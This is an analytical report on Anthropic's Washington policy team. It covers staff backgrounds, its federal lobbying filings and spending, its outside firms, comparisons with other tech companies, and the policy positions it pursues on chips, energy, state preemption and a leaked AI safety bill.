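Heck told Axios that Anthropic was "growing a bipartisan team in Washington". The company had good reason to want one, because Republicans controlled the White House and Congress and some of them regarded Anthropic as a Democratic company. According to USAfrica, Anthropic had annoyed the White House by hiring former Biden officials, including Chhabra, Elizabeth Kelly and Ben Buchanan. David Sacks accused the company of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner.

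The claim is true of the registered lobbyists in a minimal sense, since Croghan worked for Republicans and Merkel and Maturo for Democrats. The other four have less clear party ties. Cimino's committee post is weak evidence of his politics, because both parties hire staff for congressional committees and the report does not identify which one employed him.

USAfrica named Croghan and Merkel as examples of Republicans on the policy staff. Including Merkel was almost certainly a mistake, since he long worked for a Democratic senator and spent a year in a Democratic White House. Of the seven, only Croghan has a documented Republican background.

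The leadership leans the same way. Heck and Cuéllar both worked in the Obama White House, and neither has the kind of history with Republicans that would have reassured Sacks. Their time there does not prove that either is partisan, and Heck's work, on entrepreneurship abroad, was not especially political.

Anthropic has found more partisan balance outside its own staff. It hires lobbying firms with ties to each party, and its advisory council, as Anthropic (2025) announced, includes Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri who once chaired his party's Senate policy committee. The council's members advise Anthropic but do not run the policy team. Anthropic may employ more Republicans than the records show, since most team members do not appear in any filing. On the public evidence, the team includes people from both parties but is not evenly divided between them.

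### The Washington office

It is difficult to confirm that Anthropic opened the office in spring 2026, as it had promised. The second-quarter lobbying report, which Cimino signed on 20 July, gives the company's address as a private mailbox at 548 Market Street in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in November to sell shares to the public, lists the same mailbox as the company's headquarters. Neither form requires a list of branch offices, so the missing Washington address is not a sign of delay.

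On 14 September Anthropic advertised a post in Washington for someone to write its rules on conventional weapons. In the notice, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), the company says it expects all staff to spend at least 25 percent of their time in one of its offices. Anthropic therefore probably had somewhere for Washington employees to work by September, although it could have been a coworking space. Because staff can spend most of their time elsewhere, the number of desks would be a poor guide to how many people the office serves.

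The post is in the Safeguards organisation, which sets and enforces the limits on how customers may use Claude. "Policy" in the job title means the company's own rules, not legislation. The manager decides which requests involving weapons Claude should help with and which it should refuse. This is difficult because much of the knowledge is dual-use, such as engineering that can go into either a civilian drone or a guided weapon. The manager also designs tests of how much a model could contribute to weapons development and works with engineers to build systems that detect and block prohibited uses. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000 a year.

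Anthropic wants the rules to cover every class of weapon, including autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human authorisation. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The person hired will work in Washington and help define the kind of limit that led the Defense Department to blacklist the company.

The location has practical advantages. Anthropic asked for applicants with experience in places such as military research laboratories and weapons companies, and many such people already live near the capital. It also expects the manager to consult experts, government and industry, and to use their advice to improve the rules. But the government is also a customer that has tried to have some of those rules removed. Anthropic does not explain in the notice how it would keep the government's roles as adviser and customer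 separate.

This job notice does not prove that Anthropic has filled the post, but it fits Clark's 2025 plan to have both trust and safety staff and policy staff in Washington. In October 2026 Anthropic also advertised for a *Political Programs Lead* (2026) in Washington to manage its contact with candidates. If Anthropic has filled these posts, the office serves several parts of the company, and counting all its staff would overstate the size of Heck's team in the city.

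OpenAI has described its Washington office more clearly than Anthropic has. According to Hoodline's *OpenAI Turns Penn Quarter Office Into AI Showroom For Power Brokers* (2026), an AI-assisted article that draws on the Washington Business Journal, OpenAI leased about 14,500 square feet on the fifth floor of the Gallup Building, at 901 F Street NW. Its staff, like Anthropic's, had previously worked in a coworking space.

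OpenAI designed the floor mainly for visitors. It has a small area of standing desks, many meeting rooms, and a "workshop" where legislators and agency officials can try the company's products. Chan Park, who leads the office, said the Washington team would concentrate on engagement and hands-on demonstrations. Demonstrations are a sensible way to teach officials what the technology can do, and also a way to sell it, because federal agencies are potential customers.

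Anthropic planned a similar mix of uses for its office, which was to include product staff. Its job notices also describe the work of deciding what customers may not do, which Hoodline does not mention in its description of OpenAI's floor. The comparison is limited because OpenAI may employ safety staff in Washington who seldom use the office, and Anthropic may also hold demonstrations.

Other AI companies were moving into the same part of the city. In July 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker that had fought Anthropic over export controls, subleased 27,600 square feet at 1025 F Street (Cornfield, 2026, *Nvidia Signs D.C. Office Lease*). The space is nearly twice the size of OpenAI's office and a short walk from it.

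### Growth abroad

Anthropic's claim that it is expanding its policy work abroad is harder to check than its claim about Washington, because its US lobbying reports would not list an employee who dealt only with ministers in London or Tokyo.

The clearest example of expansion is in Singapore. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company had opened an office there and signed a memorandum of understanding with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions without legally binding them. The Singapore memorandum's subject is close to Anthropic's main request to the Trump administration in March 2025, which was that the government learn to test AI models itself.

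According to Constantin, Anthropic did not disclose how many people would work in Singapore. Those staff may not work on policy, since technology companies open most of their foreign offices to sell products and hire engineers. The memorandum shows that somebody at Anthropic had been negotiating with the Singaporean government, but that person could have been based anywhere.

The other visible changes are in senior leadership. Besides Cuéllar's role, Anthropic has given its former general counsel (chief lawyer) a new role coordinating with governments abroad, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. A lawyer suits some of this work because countries are writing different AI laws and Anthropic has to comply with each of them. The former general counsel is the third senior person responsible for relations with foreign governments, after Heck and Cuéllar, and it is not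 clear how they divide the work.

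## Lobbying: how it works, what it costs and what the filings show

Anthropic reports its federal lobbying to Congress every quarter on form LD-2. Each report is due 20 days after the quarter ends, according to a presentation by the law firm Skadden. Anthropic filed its first two reports for 2026 on the due date. A company with its own lobbyists doesn't have to register if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2025), and Anthropic now spends more than that on an average day.

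The House clerk and the Senate secretary publish guidance on completing the form. The clerk warns that it does not have the force of law, so companies that read the statute differently may report similar work in different ways.

### Anthropic's report, line by line

The first page of the form identifies the company and the quarter. On line 9, the company marks whether it is correcting an earlier report. Anthropic filed a correction for the second quarter of 2025, raising its reported lobbying spending from $910,000 to $920,000, according to Legilist, a database of lobbying records.

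Lobbying firms report their income from a client on line 12, while organisations that lobby for themselves, such as Anthropic, report their expenses on line 13. The expense figure is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with no breakdown. It includes the pay and overhead of registered lobbyists and any payments to outside lobbying firms. State and Federal Communications (2012), a compliance company, also lists the part of a trade association's dues that pays for lobbying and the time of employees who do some lobbying work without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist. If an economist at the Anthropic Institute spent a day compiling figures for a lobbying memo, Anthropic would have to include that day's pay but would not have to name the economist.

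The company chooses an accounting method on line 14 of the filing. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, while Methods B and C use definitions from tax law. Anthropic used Method A in the first quarter of 2026, so its total excludes state lobbying.

Each remaining page covers one general subject of the lobbying. The company enters a three-letter code for the subject on line 15, the specific issues on line 16, and the parts of the government its lobbyists contacted on line 17. Anthropic used seven codes in its second-quarter *Lobbying Report*.

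| Code | Subject | Issues Anthropic listed, April to June 2026 | Bodies contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | Computer industry | All the issues in the report, including export controls, cybersecurity and defence procurement | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury |
| SCI | Science and technology | The same list, word for word | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury |
| DEF | Defence | The same list without health, jobs and child safety | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury |
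| HCR | Health | AI in health care | House, Senate |
| CSP | Consumer protection | The KIDS Act and the GUARD Act | House, Senate |
| ENG | Energy | Energy infrastructure for AI | House, Senate |
| LBR | Labour | AI and the workforce, with three bills | House, Senate, White House |

Anthropic used only the first three codes in the first quarter, when it listed health care, energy, the workforce and the KIDS Act under the general codes. It gave these subjects their own pages in the second quarter, so the increase to seven codes does not mean that its lobbying became broader.

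Anthropic's list of numbered bills grew from three in the first quarter to twelve in the second, and it also named the annual defence authorisation bill in both. Congress numbers bills in order of introduction, and three of the nine additions have lower numbers than a Senate bill Anthropic had listed in the first quarter, so its lobbyists were taking up older bills as well as following new ones. Two of the additions, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, concern the military's use of AI, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

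Some entries on line 16 are broad or out of date. In both quarters Anthropic listed the docket number of the "diffusion rule" on chip exports, which the Trump administration had abandoned in May 2025. It also listed distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and can copy some of the other model's abilities. The entry closest to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about procurement, "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". The acceptable use policy is Anthropic's set of rules on what customers may do with its models.

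Companies do not report how much they spend lobbying on each issue, so websites that rank a client's issues by cost have to estimate. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* divides each filing's total equally among its issues. That method would assign the same amount to energy, which had three lobbyists and one broad entry, as to defence, which had seven lobbyists and a long list of bills.

Line 17 shows the clearest change between the two quarters. From January to March, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted only the House, the Senate and the White House. From April to June, they also contacted the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Axios noted in its account of the filings that Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's own models in June and that the company scrambled to negotiate. Those controls are the obvious explanation for the Commerce entry, but the form has no dates within the quarter,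 and Commerce also administers the chip controls that Anthropic had lobbied on for more than a year. Anthropic did not state why it contacted the Treasury, and the reason can't be determined from the long list of issues beside the department's name, which is the same as for Commerce.

The Defense Department does not appear on line 17 in either quarter, although Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement in both. Its lobbyists seem to have raised that subject with Congress and the White House instead. Other people may still have spoken to the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the reports cover the work of the company's lobbyists, and the seven Anthropic names do not include its chief executive or outside lawyers.

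Line 18 lists those seven lobbyists. Anthropic left the earlier government posts of four of them blank in 2026, but Legilist has entries for them from other filings. These entries show a more even political balance than the 2026 forms alone. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican congresswoman, and Leah Graham worked in George W. Bush's White House. Brian Peters worked for Jay Inslee, a Democrat. Counting Mary Croghan, three of the seven have Republican backgrounds and three have Democratic ones. Anthony Cimino's party ties are unclear.

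In the last lines of its first-quarter filing, Anthropic reported no foreign interests and no lobbyists convicted of crimes such as bribery or fraud.

### What Anthropic does not have to report

The largest omission results from the choice of Method A, which uses the act's own definitions of lobbying. Under this method, a company does not have to report its spending on state, local and grassroots lobbying (campaigns to get the public to press officials), according to *New Joint Congressional Guidance Applies to Upcoming July 2009 Lobbying Disclosures* (2009), a note on the rules for registrants. Companies that use the tax definitions must include that spending.

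Much of Anthropic's best-known policy work has been in the states. Its federal reports do not have to include what it spent on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 or on lobbying in Illinois. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI were supporting opposing bills in Illinois. The act also does not cover talks with foreign governments, such as those that led to the Singapore memorandum.

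The act's definition of a lobbying contact also excludes testimony to congressional committees and replies to federal agencies' public requests for comments. Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and Anthropic's comment on the diffusion rule therefore do not count as contacts, although both were attempts to influence federal policy.

The LD-2 figures also exclude election spending. The $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action in February 2026 is almost three times what the company reported for federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to June 2026.

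### Spending by quarter

Anthropic's reported federal lobbying spending grew from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to almost $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. The figures below are from Legilist, except the one for the second quarter of 2026, which is from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

| Year | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December | Total |
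|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $220,000 | $250,000 | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $360,000 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 | $840,000 | $3,130,000 |
| 2026 | $1,560,000 | $1,970,000 | Over $1,970,000 | | $3,530,000 (first half) |

Anthropic spent $400,000 more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and 2.8 times as much as in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's first-quarter lobbying spending more than quadrupled in a year, from $360,000 to $1.56 million, an increase of 333 percent. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported a rise of 344 percent, a widely quoted figure that is slightly too high because it is based on spending rounded to $1.6 million.

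Anthropic's lobbying spending rose most sharply before the company announced its policy expansion in March 2026. It rose by 156 percent between the first and second quarters of 2025, when Congress was considering the moratorium on state AI laws, and by 86 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The announcement came on 11 March, less than three weeks before that quarter ended, so it can have had little to do with the increase. Spending rose by another 26 percent in the next quarter, the first full quarter under the expanded policy operation.

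The one decline, in the last quarter of 2025, is odd because Anthropic was hiring more outside lobbyists at the time. David Sacks also accused the company of regulatory capture that October, and Amodei visited Washington in December. Neither the filings nor the press coverage explains the decline. It may mean very little, because one quarter's costs can vary with the timing of salaries, trade association dues and consultants' bills.

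### The outside firms

Outside firms lobby for Anthropic alongside its own staff. Each firm registers separately and reports its income from Anthropic. An outside lobbyist's name appears in the firm's filings, not in Anthropic's.

| Firm | Start of work for Anthropic | Party ties | Reported fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquia Group | March 2023 | Founded by Republican lobbyists | $620,000 to September 2025 |
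| Tower 19 | Before October 2025 | Democratic | $220,000 to September 2025 |
| Continental Strategy | May 2025 | Founded by Republican lobbyists | $180,000 to September 2025 |
| Fierce Government Relations | 1 November 2025 | Republican | Not stated |
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | 17 December 2025 | Two of four lobbyists list Republican posts | Not stated |
| Avenue Solutions | 1 January 2026 | Democratic | Not stated |
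| Navigators Global | Not stated | Not stated | None reported |

Legis1 reports the fees and the starting dates for Aquia and Continental. The Washington Examiner reports the party ties of the first three firms and Avenue. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic PBC* lists Navigators Global with one filing and no reported spending. Anthropic also hired Ballard Partners during its dispute with the Trump administration.

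A registration's effective date can be several weeks before its filing date. Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) took effect on 1 November, but the firm signed it on 1 December. All six lobbyists named in the registration had worked for Republicans. One had been an assistant to President Trump in his first term, and another policy director for the New York Republican Elise Stefanik. The firm expected to lobby on the administration's AI Action Plan, export controls, and energy and permitting.

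Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) is much vaguer. The firm described the subject of its lobbying as the "safety, development and use of artificial intelligence", which would cover almost anything Anthropic might want to lobby on.

Three of the firms began work for Anthropic between 1 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. By then Anthropic was in conflict with the White House over AI regulation, but its dispute with the Pentagon had not become public. The choice of firms suggests the company was trying to improve its access to Republicans without giving up on Democrats.

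### Do published totals count outside firms twice?

Several published totals for Anthropic's lobbying are higher than the sums in its own reports, in most cases probably because someone added the outside firms' income to Anthropic's expenses. A company that lobbies for itself must already include its payments to outside firms on line 13 of its own reports, so adding the firms' income counts the same money twice.

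Legis1 put Anthropic's cumulative lobbying spending at $4.94 million up to September 2025, while Anthropic's own reports for the same period add up to $3.01 million. Adding the three outside firms' fees of $1.02 million brings the sum to $4.03 million. The remaining difference of $910,000 equals the amount in the first version of Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2025. Legis1 seems to have counted the outside firms' fees twice and included both the original and corrected versions of that report.

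The Washington Examiner's total of just over $5.1 million by the end of 2025 also combines Anthropic's own reports, which add up to $3.85 million, with the newspaper's estimates of outside firms' fees, which come to roughly $1.25 million. For the third quarter of 2025, the newspaper gave $1.18 million and Anthropic reported $1.01 million. For the fourth, the figures were $1.1 million and $840,000. If the differences are outside fees, those fees rose from about $170,000 to $260,000 while Anthropic's other lobbying costs fell. The newspaper based its claim of a 511 percent increase on its higher figures, which it described as monthly although they are quarterly.

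This explanation assumes that Anthropic followed the rules and included its payments to outside firms in its own figure. Nobody outside the company can confirm that, since line 13 is a single number, but omitting those payments would be a serious mistake.

The same problem probably affects the most prominent estimate for the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million.

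*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, also gives a lower total for the third quarter, nearly $6 million. POGO's figures are therefore about $1.5 million to $1.7 million higher in each quarter, a plausible amount for three large companies to pay outside firms. Part of the gap could come from OpenAI, whose nonprofit arm has filed separately from its business. The nonprofit reported $150,000 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), so its spending is probably too small to explain most of the gap.

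By the lower figures, the three companies' spending rose by about a third between the second and third quarters, so POGO may have overstated the amount and understated the growth.

The combined total also limits how much Anthropic could have spent. 24 Orë reported that the quarter was a record for each of the three companies, so Anthropic spent more than its previous high of $1.97 million. Nvidia and OpenAI together must have spent more than the $2.45 million they reported for the second quarter, which leaves at most about $3.5 million for Anthropic. Even the lowest figure in this range would bring Anthropic's total for the first nine months of 2026 to $5.5 million.

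### Comparison with other companies

Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI or Nvidia, but much less than the largest technology companies. The figures below are for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | Issue One | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | $3.57 million (Google only) |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | $2.69 million |
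| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Nearly $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Not given |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The two sources differ most on Alphabet because the company files through several subsidiaries, including Google and YouTube, and Issue One added their filings together. The smaller difference for Microsoft may have a similar cause.

*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) combines the two AI developers' lobbying spending, for a total of $3.17 million. Together they spent more than Nvidia, as did Anthropic alone, but OpenAI alone spent slightly less.

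Anthropic only recently began spending more than OpenAI on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI's business arm spent $560,000. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in that half-year, both hardly changed from earlier years.

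Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta still ranked first among the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5.9 million.

These comparisons probably understate Anthropic's weight in debates about AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the largest companies also lobby on subjects such as content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy. Nearly everything in Anthropic's reports concerns AI. Since no company reports its costs by issue, the filings don't show whether Meta spends more than Anthropic on lobbying about AI alone.

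The gap also shows in the number of lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, including those at outside firms. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. Of the 324, 31 worked at outside firms and represented at least two of the six companies. A firm with several AI clients may know more about Congress's plans, but its clients can want opposite things, as Anthropic and Nvidia do on chip exports.

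Companies and other groups paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Does the spending buy access?

Issue One, a bipartisan group that campaigns for political reform, argues that technology companies use their money to get privileged access to officials. In its July analysis it wrote that powerful corporations were "buying their way into the room" and rewriting rules to protect themselves. It put the spending of 11 companies and their leading trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of 2026. (The subheading assigns this sum to April to June, but the stated average of $230,000 a day fits only a six-month period.)

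Michael Beckel, who directs the group's work on money in politics, made a milder version of the argument to Munis, saying that companies in every sector "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives". On this view, lobbying can do harm without a bribe or even a changed vote, because officials have limited time and people who can't afford lobbyists get less of it.

Issue One's main examples involve companies other than Anthropic. They include the appointment of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a White House advisory council on AI, and the White House's intervention to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia on lobbying in a quarter when the administration restricted Anthropic's products. In July 2025, Axios observed that Nvidia was winning major concessions while spending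 less on lobbying than other technology giants. Lobbying spending therefore seems to be a poor measure of access, at least at the White House, where personal relations with the president may matter more.

Anthropic has lobbied for transparency laws and funded a group that supports AI safety rules. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is too sweeping for Anthropic, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. But a company that supports regulation can still have better access than the public and use it to get rules that suit its business.

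Anthropic argues that it should engage with Washington because lawmakers need to know what is coming. In September 2025, Jack Clark said he wanted members of Congress to understand how quickly AI would grow. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company's statement about the donation, which called for "good policy" and "flexible regulation". Axios described Anthropic's lobbying in early 2026 as partly an effort to keep agencies informed about its latest models.

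This argument has considerable merit, because Anthropic knows things about unreleased models that no congressional office could find out alone, and an official who refused to meet AI companies would write worse rules. But it doesn't address Beckel's point, because informing lawmakers requires access to them and the company chooses what to tell them. An official who hears often from Anthropic and seldom from its critics may be well informed about AI and still have a one-sided view of how to regulate it.

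### Position and effect

A company does not have to state on an LD-2 what it asked for. For the AI OVERWATCH Act, Anthropic wrote only "matters related to export controls and distillation". That entry does not show whether Anthropic wanted Congress to pass, amend or reject the bill. Nvidia and AMD also lobbied on export controls in early 2026, and Nvidia had publicly attacked Anthropic's position on them.

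The moratorium on state AI laws is a clearer example. For the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic reported lobbying on the AI provisions in the reconciliation bill (Trump's tax and spending bill). The public knows from press reports and Amodei's article in The New York Times that Anthropic opposed the moratorium, but a company that supported it could have used the same wording in its filing.

The filings show even less about whether lobbying worked. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025, just after a quarter in which Anthropic's lobbying costs more than doubled, but many others also opposed the provision. The filings don't record which officials a lobbyist persuaded or what those officials would have done otherwise.

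Comparing spending with outcomes over time does not solve this problem, because companies tend to lobby more when they are in trouble. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on lobbying than in any earlier quarter, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models. The lobbying may have failed to prevent the controls, or Anthropic may have increased its spending in response to them.

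## What the policy team asks governments to do

In March 2026, Anthropic named five policy priorities without tying any of them to a specific bill. By the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic from training its next model. The company's demands on safety changed much more in those months than those on chips, energy or competition with China.

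### Chip exports and distillation

Anthropic wants the United States to keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers and to enforce the limits better. Its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* names three bills that would each do part of this:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let congressional committees review, and try to block, licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as Congress reviews large arms sales.
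- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location, which would help the Commerce Department find smuggled ones.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. It would press allied countries whose firms sell such machines to adopt limits as strict as the American ones.

The bills deal with different weaknesses in the controls. An administration can relax its own rules, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20. Smugglers can evade the rules, and China can learn to make better chips itself. In its filing, Anthropic did not state a position on any of the three bills, but they fit what it has asked for since 2025.

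Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, gets around all three. It takes much less computing power than building the same abilities from scratch, and the developer needs only accounts with the company that runs the stronger model. The filing does not show what remedy Anthropic wants. A rule against distillation by Chinese companies would fit the security argument, while a general ban would also protect Anthropic from American startups that train models on Claude's answers.

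Chip controls do Anthropic little harm, because it buys chips rather than selling them, and they hold back some of its competitors. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's own models, which showed the company that the same powers can hurt it.

All three bills were pending when Anthropic signed its report on 20 July. Congress passed no new AI laws between mid-September and early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The argument over chips continued. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post by a former Goldman Sachs employee, said that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed over China all year. Huang privately briefed two House committees in the first week of December and was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

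### Energy bills and data centres

A data centre can raise household electricity bills by adding to the cost of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines and substations for a data centre, and recovers the money over 30 years from all its one million customers. Each household would pay $20 a year, before interest, for equipment that serves the data centre. If the data centre closed after ten years, the customers would still owe $400 million.

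It can also raise bills by pushing up the price of power. When demand grows faster than supply, utilities have to buy from more expensive plants, and everyone pays the higher price.

Ratepayer protections usually address grid costs. Regulators can put data centres in a separate customer class that pays for its own lines and signs long contracts with a charge for leaving early. Protecting ratepayers from higher power prices is harder, because somebody has to estimate what the price would have been without the data centre.

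In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies "should pay to absorb rate increases" and that Anthropic had already pledged to do so. Taken literally, this covers both kinds of cost. It would make Anthropic's computing more expensive, but it could also make data centres and power supply easier to build, because communities have less reason to fight a project that does not raise their bills. The company lists these "infrastructure investments" as a separate priority.

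Amodei described public hostility to data centres as "largely a symbol" of wider fears about AI and the economy. He may be partly right, but households whose bills have gone up have reason to complain even if they aren't worried about losing jobs.

Anthropic has not tied its demand to a particular federal bill. Much of this work falls to the states, because state commissions set most household electricity rates. State politics had moved in favour of ratepayer protections by late 2026. Parekh wrote that candidates for governor who had promised tougher rules for data centres won in November in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

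### What "democratic leadership" means

Anthropic left "democratic leadership in AI" undefined in March, but Amodei's essays show what it means in practice. Abroad, it means that the United States and other democracies should develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do. This goal is one reason for the chip controls and one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a halt to AI development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

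In September 2026 he proposed that the United States try to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

At home, the phrase means limits on what democratic governments may do with AI. In his June essay, Amodei warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. He also warned that an AI system could work out the private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which current civil liberties law does not anticipate. He proposed that fully autonomous weapons be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

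The two halves of this priority are awkward to pursue together, because Anthropic needs the US government to keep democracies ahead in AI but also wants to limit that government's use of the technology. The domestic half has caused the company more trouble, because it includes the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### From transparency to binding rules

Until June 2026, Anthropic's main request on safety was that governments require disclosure, as California's SB 53 does. Amodei wrote in his June essay that this had been the right request while the risks were uncertain, because detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He wrote that it was now "time to go beyond transparency" because he thought Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview had ended that uncertainty by showing that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

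He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. An independent tester would examine every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks or have it withdrawn. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to report incidents promptly and protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

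Anthropic's staff turned these ideas into legislative text and took it to members of Congress. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the companies periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

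Much of the trouble with this draft comes from the word "imminent". A model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon might do no harm until months after its release, and testers can rarely show that a particular attack is about to happen. The government might therefore have to allow a model that its own testers considered dangerous. The rule on payment is also weak, because an evaluator who displeases a company can lose the next contract even if no single fee depends on the findings.

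Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He thought the text read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Other safety advocates were angry too, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company "found itself on the defensive".

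Anthropic's explanations of the draft, which covers the company's central issue, are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson said that it represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had promoted since June, and called them "sensible policies". Within days the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on 7 December Amodei, the chief executive, said that some congressional offices had asked for the language, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the document.

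### State laws

The October draft would also have preempted some state AI laws. When the company called for a "clear" federal framework in March, as Axios reported, it left open whether it would accept preemption of state laws in exchange.

Obernolte and Trahan had proposed such a trade in June. Their first draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

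In November Amodei took a clearer position, writing that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). "Primarily" and "most" leave Anthropic some room to accept preemption on particular subjects. Still, this position would cost the company more than the one in the leaked draft, because it would have to comply with both the federal law and any stricter state laws.

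### The November plan

Amodei published his outline for a federal law on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It has five parts.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally. SB 53 and similar laws focus on models released to customers. Amodei wanted to cover internal models because they can also malfunction or be stolen. Companies would disclose serious incidents to the public but give sensitive details only to regulators or independent evaluators.

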